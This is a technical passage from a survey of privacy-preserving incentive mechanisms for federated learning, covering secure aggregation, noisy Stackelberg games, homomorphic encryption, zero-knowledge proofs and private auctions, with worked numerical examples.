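None of these mechanisms protects both the client's data and its valuation of privacy. The noise a client adds to its update hides its records, but the server can still see how much noise the client chose to add. If a health app user chooses a smaller privacy budget after a diagnosis, the server can notice the change.

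The token scheme reveals the least because every client that stays has the same budget, but quitting still gives the server information. If owners with a diagnosis tend to leave after ten rounds and the others after forty, the server can guess who is ill just from when they leave.

Fleischer and Lyu's contract would prevent this by paying ill owners enough that they are as likely to stay as the others. But the server would have to check who is ill, which it can't do while the records stay on clients' phones. Clients could instead add noise to the valuations they report, though the server would then pay some of them too little. The simplest protection is probably to require the same strong noise from everyone and pay enough that hardly anyone refuses. This would be expensive and make the model less accurate.

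The problem is smaller for organisations. A hospital's reluctance to share probably depends more on its lawyers and regulators than on any one patient's record, so its price reveals little about individual patients.

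## Can clients' payoffs be hidden while the game is still solved?

A server needs the result of a calculation to choose a payment, but it may not need to see the inputs. Clients could mask their costs before summing them, add noise to them, or find the equilibrium by exchanging messages, so that nobody holds everyone's payoff function.

### Adding up costs under masks

Secure aggregation suits the shared-reward game, where the best reward depends only on the sum of the active clients' unit costs. Suppose the clients with costs of 1.5 and 4 agree on a random number, say 372, without telling the server. The cheaper client adds it to its cost and sends 373.5. The other subtracts it and sends −368. The masks cancel when the server adds the two messages, so it sees only 5.5 and offers a reward of 4.5. (In practice the numbers wrap round at a large limit, like the hours on a clock, so a single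 masked message gives no hint of the cost behind it.)

Two clients can't hide their costs from each other this way, because each can work out the total from the reward and subtract its own cost. The server may also learn more than the total when it finds out which clients are active. Suppose a third client has a cost of 7, so the first total is 12.5. With three clients, any client whose cost is at least half the total should stay out, so the server announces a threshold of 6.25 and the third client withdraws. The other two send their costs again under new masks, and the server can subtract the new total, 5.5, from 12.5 to get the third client's cost.

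When each client has its own price, the server needs to know more than a sum. In the earlier CPU-price example, it should offer about 5.3 to the client whose task takes 1 unit of work and 12 to the client whose task takes 2. If it knows only that the tasks add up to 3 units, it can't tell which client should get which price.

In the participation-price game, clients could do the missing arithmetic themselves. It follows from the equations of Luo and colleagues that a client who joins some of the time should choose the probability $q_n$ for which

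$$4c_n q_n^3 = \frac{\alpha h_n}{R}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} - v_n\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is again what one more unit of budget is worth to the server. The server could announce a trial value of $\lambda$, let every client work out its own probability and price, and use secure aggregation to add up the resulting bills. If the total came out over budget, it would raise $\lambda$ and try again. It would need no individual costs for this, but clients would be setting their own prices, and any of them could simply ask for more.

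### Adding noise, then repairing the result

Clients can also add noise to the figures they report. The difficulty is that a game with noisy inputs may have a very different solution, or none. Fioretto, Mitridati and Van Hentenryck (2020), in *Differential Privacy for Stackelberg Games*, designed a remedy for energy markets. The leader in their game decides which power plants to run, and has to anticipate gas prices because some of the plants burn gas. The gas market is a follower, and its customers' demand is the secret. The method has four steps:

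1. The gas operator adds random noise to every customer's demand and sends the noisy figures to the leader.
2. The leader uses them to forecast gas prices, makes a tentative choice of power plants, and sends that choice back.
3. The gas operator forecasts its own costs and prices under that choice, again from the noisy demands.
4. It then looks for the demands closest to the noisy ones at which the gas market would function and its costs and prices would stay close to the forecasts. The leader solves the game with these repaired figures.

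The repair doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee as long as it doesn't use the true demands again, because further processing of a differentially private result can't make it less private.

Fioretto and colleagues tested the method on a model of the gas and electricity networks in the north-eastern United States. The noise is meant to hide a change in one customer's demand, and the noise scale in the table is the size of that change. Even in the most heavily loaded case, the median demand was only 338 MWh.

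| Noise scale | Cases solved, noise only | Cases solved, repaired | Error in leader's cost, noise only | Error in leader's cost, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MWh | 71% | 99% | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| 100 MWh | 18% | 95% | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 MWh | 4% | 91% | 23% | 0.14% |

The errors cover only the cases the solver solved. The repaired cases it failed to solve reached a one-hour time limit.

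At the highest noise level, the repaired demands were 36 times closer to the true ones than the noisy demands were. Noise that strong shouldn't allow such accuracy, so the extra information probably came from the price forecasts. In the experiments, Fioretto and colleagues simulated these forecasts by adding modest errors to the original gas prices, but the privacy proof requires forecasts based on noisy demands and public information. The repair might work less well with forecasts that meet this requirement.

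In the shared-reward game, the effect of noise depends mainly on the number of clients. Suppose each client adds noise with a scale of 1 to its unit cost. With two clients, the total of the reported costs is typically off by about 2, which reduces the server's payoff by 12% to 16%. With 100 clients, the total is off by about 14, but the best reward depends on the total divided by 99, which is off by only about 0.14. The noise doesn't average out this way when the server sets individual prices.

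### Finding the equilibrium by exchanging messages

Clients can keep their payoff functions to themselves if they work out their own responses and send only those. Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, built this into ordinary training. In every round, each client compares what one more record would cost it with what that record would bring it, and adjusts the size of its training set accordingly:

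$$N_{i,r+1} = N_{i,r} - \gamma\,(\text{marginal cost} - \text{marginal benefit}).$$

Here $N_{i,r}$ is the number of records client $i$ uses in round $r$, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. The client sends the new number along with its model, and the server sends every client the full list of numbers. This adds almost no communication. If the clients' payoffs are suitably curved, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed percentage every round.

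The game involves no payments, and the messages reveal a lot. If $\gamma$ is 100 and a client goes from 500 records to 480, its marginal cost exceeds its marginal benefit by 0.2, so a server that knows the marginal benefit can calculate the marginal cost. Yuan and Wang give clients less information about one another by replacing the other clients' privacy budgets with an estimated average, but the server still has to pay each client.

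The server and its clients could also set payments by bargaining. *Alternating Offer-Based Payment Allocation for Privacy Non-Disclosure in Federated Learning* describes negotiations that don't require clients to disclose private information. But when a client rejects one offer and accepts the next, the server still learns roughly what that client will accept.

Adding differential privacy to the messages also has a limit. *Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games* (2026) combines a privacy guarantee with convergence to the exact equilibrium, in games where each player's payoff depends on its own choice and an aggregate of everyone's choices. The guarantee covers only cost functions that behave alike near the equilibrium. This restriction is hard to avoid, since different equilibria would reveal that the cost functions differ. In the shared-reward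 game, a client with a cost of 1.5 contributes a different amount from one with a cost of 2.5, so such a guarantee wouldn't hide which cost a client has.

Encryption can hide the messages themselves. The Paillier cryptosystem lets anyone add encrypted numbers together, or multiply one by a known number, without being able to read them. Erdayandi and Mustafa (2024), in *PP-LEM*, used it for a Stackelberg game in which households with solar panels sell electricity to their neighbours. At a price of $p$ cents, a buyer wants

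$$x = \frac{a - p}{\theta}$$

kilowatt-hours, where $a$ describes its needs and $\theta$ is a constant. The sellers encrypt their prices. A buyer with $a = 40.1$ and $\theta = 25$ multiplies the encrypted price by −1, adds 40.1 and divides by 25. If the price is 15.1 cents, the result is an encrypted demand of 1 kilowatt-hour, and the buyer has seen neither number.

To adjust their prices, the sellers need a weighted sum of the squares of these demands. Paillier encryption can't square a number, so each buyer picks a random number $r$ and prepares encryptions of $x - r$ and $2rx - r^2$. After decrypting them, the sellers square the first and add the second, which gives $x^2$. An aggregator combines the second terms of all buyers beforehand, so the sellers learn only the total. (The published algorithm multiplies $x - r$ by $\theta/2$ before the squaring, which gives a wrong total unless $\theta$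 is 2. Multiplying by the square root of $\theta/2$ would correct this.)

In simulations with 200 households and a one-hour trading slot, solving the game took between 520 and 1,966 seconds. A single iteration took about 40 to 50 seconds, although the paper's abstract describes clearing the market "within the order of seconds". With 100 sellers and 100 buyers, the paper's formula gives 20.5 megabytes of messages per iteration, or about 640 megabytes for the 31 iterations that one simulation needed. This total is roughly what 100 clients upload in one round of training the digit-recognition network of McMahan and colleagues. A federated learning game of the same form would have one server in place of the 100 sellers, which would reduce the messages to about 0.2 megabytes per iteration.

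Unlike noise, encryption doesn't change the solution. *Privacy preserving distributed optimization using homomorphic encryption* (2018) proves for a related method that participants learn nothing beyond what they must know. But such guarantees depend on which participants cooperate. In Erdayandi and Mustafa's market, everyone follows the protocol, and all sellers share one decryption key. If the aggregator passed the buyers' messages to any seller, that seller could read each buyer's demand.

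### Secrecy does not make clients honest

Masks and encryption hide the costs that clients report, whether or not those costs are true. Suppose a client with a unit cost of 4 reports 2. The server then receives a total of 3.5 instead of 5.5 and offers a reward of 6.5 instead of 4.5. If both clients contribute according to their true costs, the lying client's profit rises by 44%, from 0.33 to 0.48, and the server's payoff falls from about 1.48 to 1.30. The honest client's profit also rises by 44%, so it has no incentive to object. If both clients report zero, the reward rises to 10 and the server's payoff falls to 0.36.

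The server will notice a discrepancy, because it expected 1.86 units of data and received 1.18. If it can see each client's contribution, it can also calculate the true costs. But it never saw the individual reports, so it can't tell which client lied.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could help with this. *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) suggests using them with secure aggregation so that clients can prove they computed their updates correctly. A client could likewise seal its reported cost cryptographically and later prove that its contribution matches the report. To match its claim of 2, the client in the example would have to use so much data that it would lose 0.40.

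The client with the lower cost would still gain by reporting a cost of 0.5 and acting on it, as in the earlier example of deception. The proof shows that a client has used its reported cost consistently, but that cost may be false.

A client can also give a valid proof about the wrong number. In *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026) tested a blockchain contract in which clients prove that the quality score of their update is above a threshold without publishing the score. Nothing ties the proof to the score the coordinator assigned, so a client could make up a passing score. Sendros and colleagues suggest that the coordinator sign each score. Nobody could sign for a client's costs in the same way, except perhaps costs that appear on a bill, such as electricity.

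### What payments and contributions give away

Even if the reports stay secret, the server has to pay each client. In the shared-reward game, each client's share of the reward equals its share of the data, so its payment reveals its unit cost just as its contribution does. A bank that handled the payments could also calculate the costs if it knew the reward and the total amount of data.

Equal payments would reveal much less, but they reward good and bad work equally. In the private version of Sendros and colleagues' contract, clients with equal stakes that pass the threshold receive equal shares, while in the public version shares also depend on the scores. Suppose 20 honest clients score 75 and a cheater runs ten fake clients that score 50, just enough to pass. The cheater gets 25% of the money if the scores are public and 33% if they are hidden.

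In simulations on MNIST with 30 clients, hiding the scores made the cheaters' share about 2.4 times as large. Part of the problem was the score, which measures how closely an update resembles the average of all updates. Honest updates shrink as the model improves, so an update of pure noise makes up a growing part of the average and resembles it more. The score for noise rose from 0.12 in the second round to 0.50 in the tenth. In late rounds, a persistent cheater could take most of the reward by sending noise.

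The contract's privacy was also limited, because the coordinator still saw every update and score, and anyone could link payments to blockchain addresses. Sendros and colleagues project that the private version would incur 2.29 times as much in blockchain fees, measured in units of computation, once it verified real proofs (the experiment used a stand-in). *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) proposes combining secure aggregation with rewards and estimates a cost of $0.001 per round for 10,000 contributors, but this estimate comes from analysis and was not tested in a deployment.

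A complete solution would have to hide everything in the table, from the other clients as well as from the server.

| What must stay hidden | How it reveals a client's cost | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported cost | Directly | Secure aggregation if a total is enough, otherwise encrypted calculation |
| Totals for small or changing groups | By subtraction | Large groups, or noise |
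| Each contribution | Through the client's response function | Secure aggregation during training, with encrypted calculation of rewards |
| Each payment | Through the payment rule | Equal payments, or payments that nobody can link to a client |
| Each refusal | It suggests that the offer doesn't cover the client's cost | An offer that hardly anyone refuses |

Hiding contributions makes it harder to catch free-riders, so clients would also need a way to prove that they had done the work.

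### Which combinations are possible?

A second-price auction makes honesty the best choice, but it can't keep all unnecessary information from the auctioneer without cryptography. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021) proves that with three or more bidders, any sequence of questions that carries out the second-price rule will sometimes reveal a difference between bids that has no effect on the outcome. A first-price auction can avoid this, but it pays the winning client its own bid, so clients have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

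An auction can give two bidders complete privacy, but it is slow. *Approximate Privacy* (2009) cites a result by Brandt and Sandholm that essentially the only perfectly private method is to move the price one step at a time. If bids are in cents and can go up to about €10,000, this may take a million steps, whereas a sealed bid can be sent in 20 bits.

*Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2025) shows that privacy from the auctioneer also conflicts with privacy from other bidders. An auctioneer that stops asking questions once it knows the outcome learns less, but bidders can infer something about their rivals from when it stops. Under fairly general conditions, every procedure without cryptography or a trusted mediator must reveal unnecessary information to either the auctioneer or the bidders.

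Protecting the losers' privacy can allow the auctioneer to cheat. Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, study a seller facing several buyers, but the argument also applies to a buyer facing several sellers, such as a server paying clients. Suppose the server slowly raises its offer to three clients with costs of €3, €5 and €8. One client accepts at €3 and another at €5, and the server stops without learning the third client's cost. The first client wins and should be paid €5. But the server knows that this client would accept €3, and can pay that by pretending that a rival also accepted at €3. If the server lowers its offer instead, it never learns the winner's exact cost, but it learns that the third client's cost is €8.

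Nakamura and Okamoto prove that this dilemma is unavoidable with at least three bidders and three possible values, if the seller follows fixed rules and questions bidders privately. To protect the losers, the seller must use its first useful question to separate the highest possible value from all the others. Once a bidder reports the highest value, the seller can predict all of that bidder's later answers. It can therefore question everyone else first and then make up a story that justifies the highest price.

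Cryptography offers a way round these results. In principle, the clients and the server could calculate the outcome jointly from encrypted bids and reveal only the winner and the price. Bidding honestly would still be best, because the payment rule is the same. But the price would still equal one loser's cost, so revealing it would disclose that cost. Clients might also lie because of what the result reveals about them, a problem that *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) addresses. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) combines privacy with an efficient outcome, but achieves only approximate honesty.

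Cryptography cannot eliminate the information rent. As long as the client knows its own cost and is free to refuse, the revelation principle implies that no encrypted protocol can give the server a higher expected payoff than the 2.67 it gets from the best menu in the earlier example.

Encryption could help the client keep that rent. The server wouldn't know who had chosen which offer if many clients chose from the same menu, the server saw only their combined update, and nobody could link payments to clients. It then couldn't single out a low-cost hospital for a worse offer the next time. None of the systems described above has all these protections.
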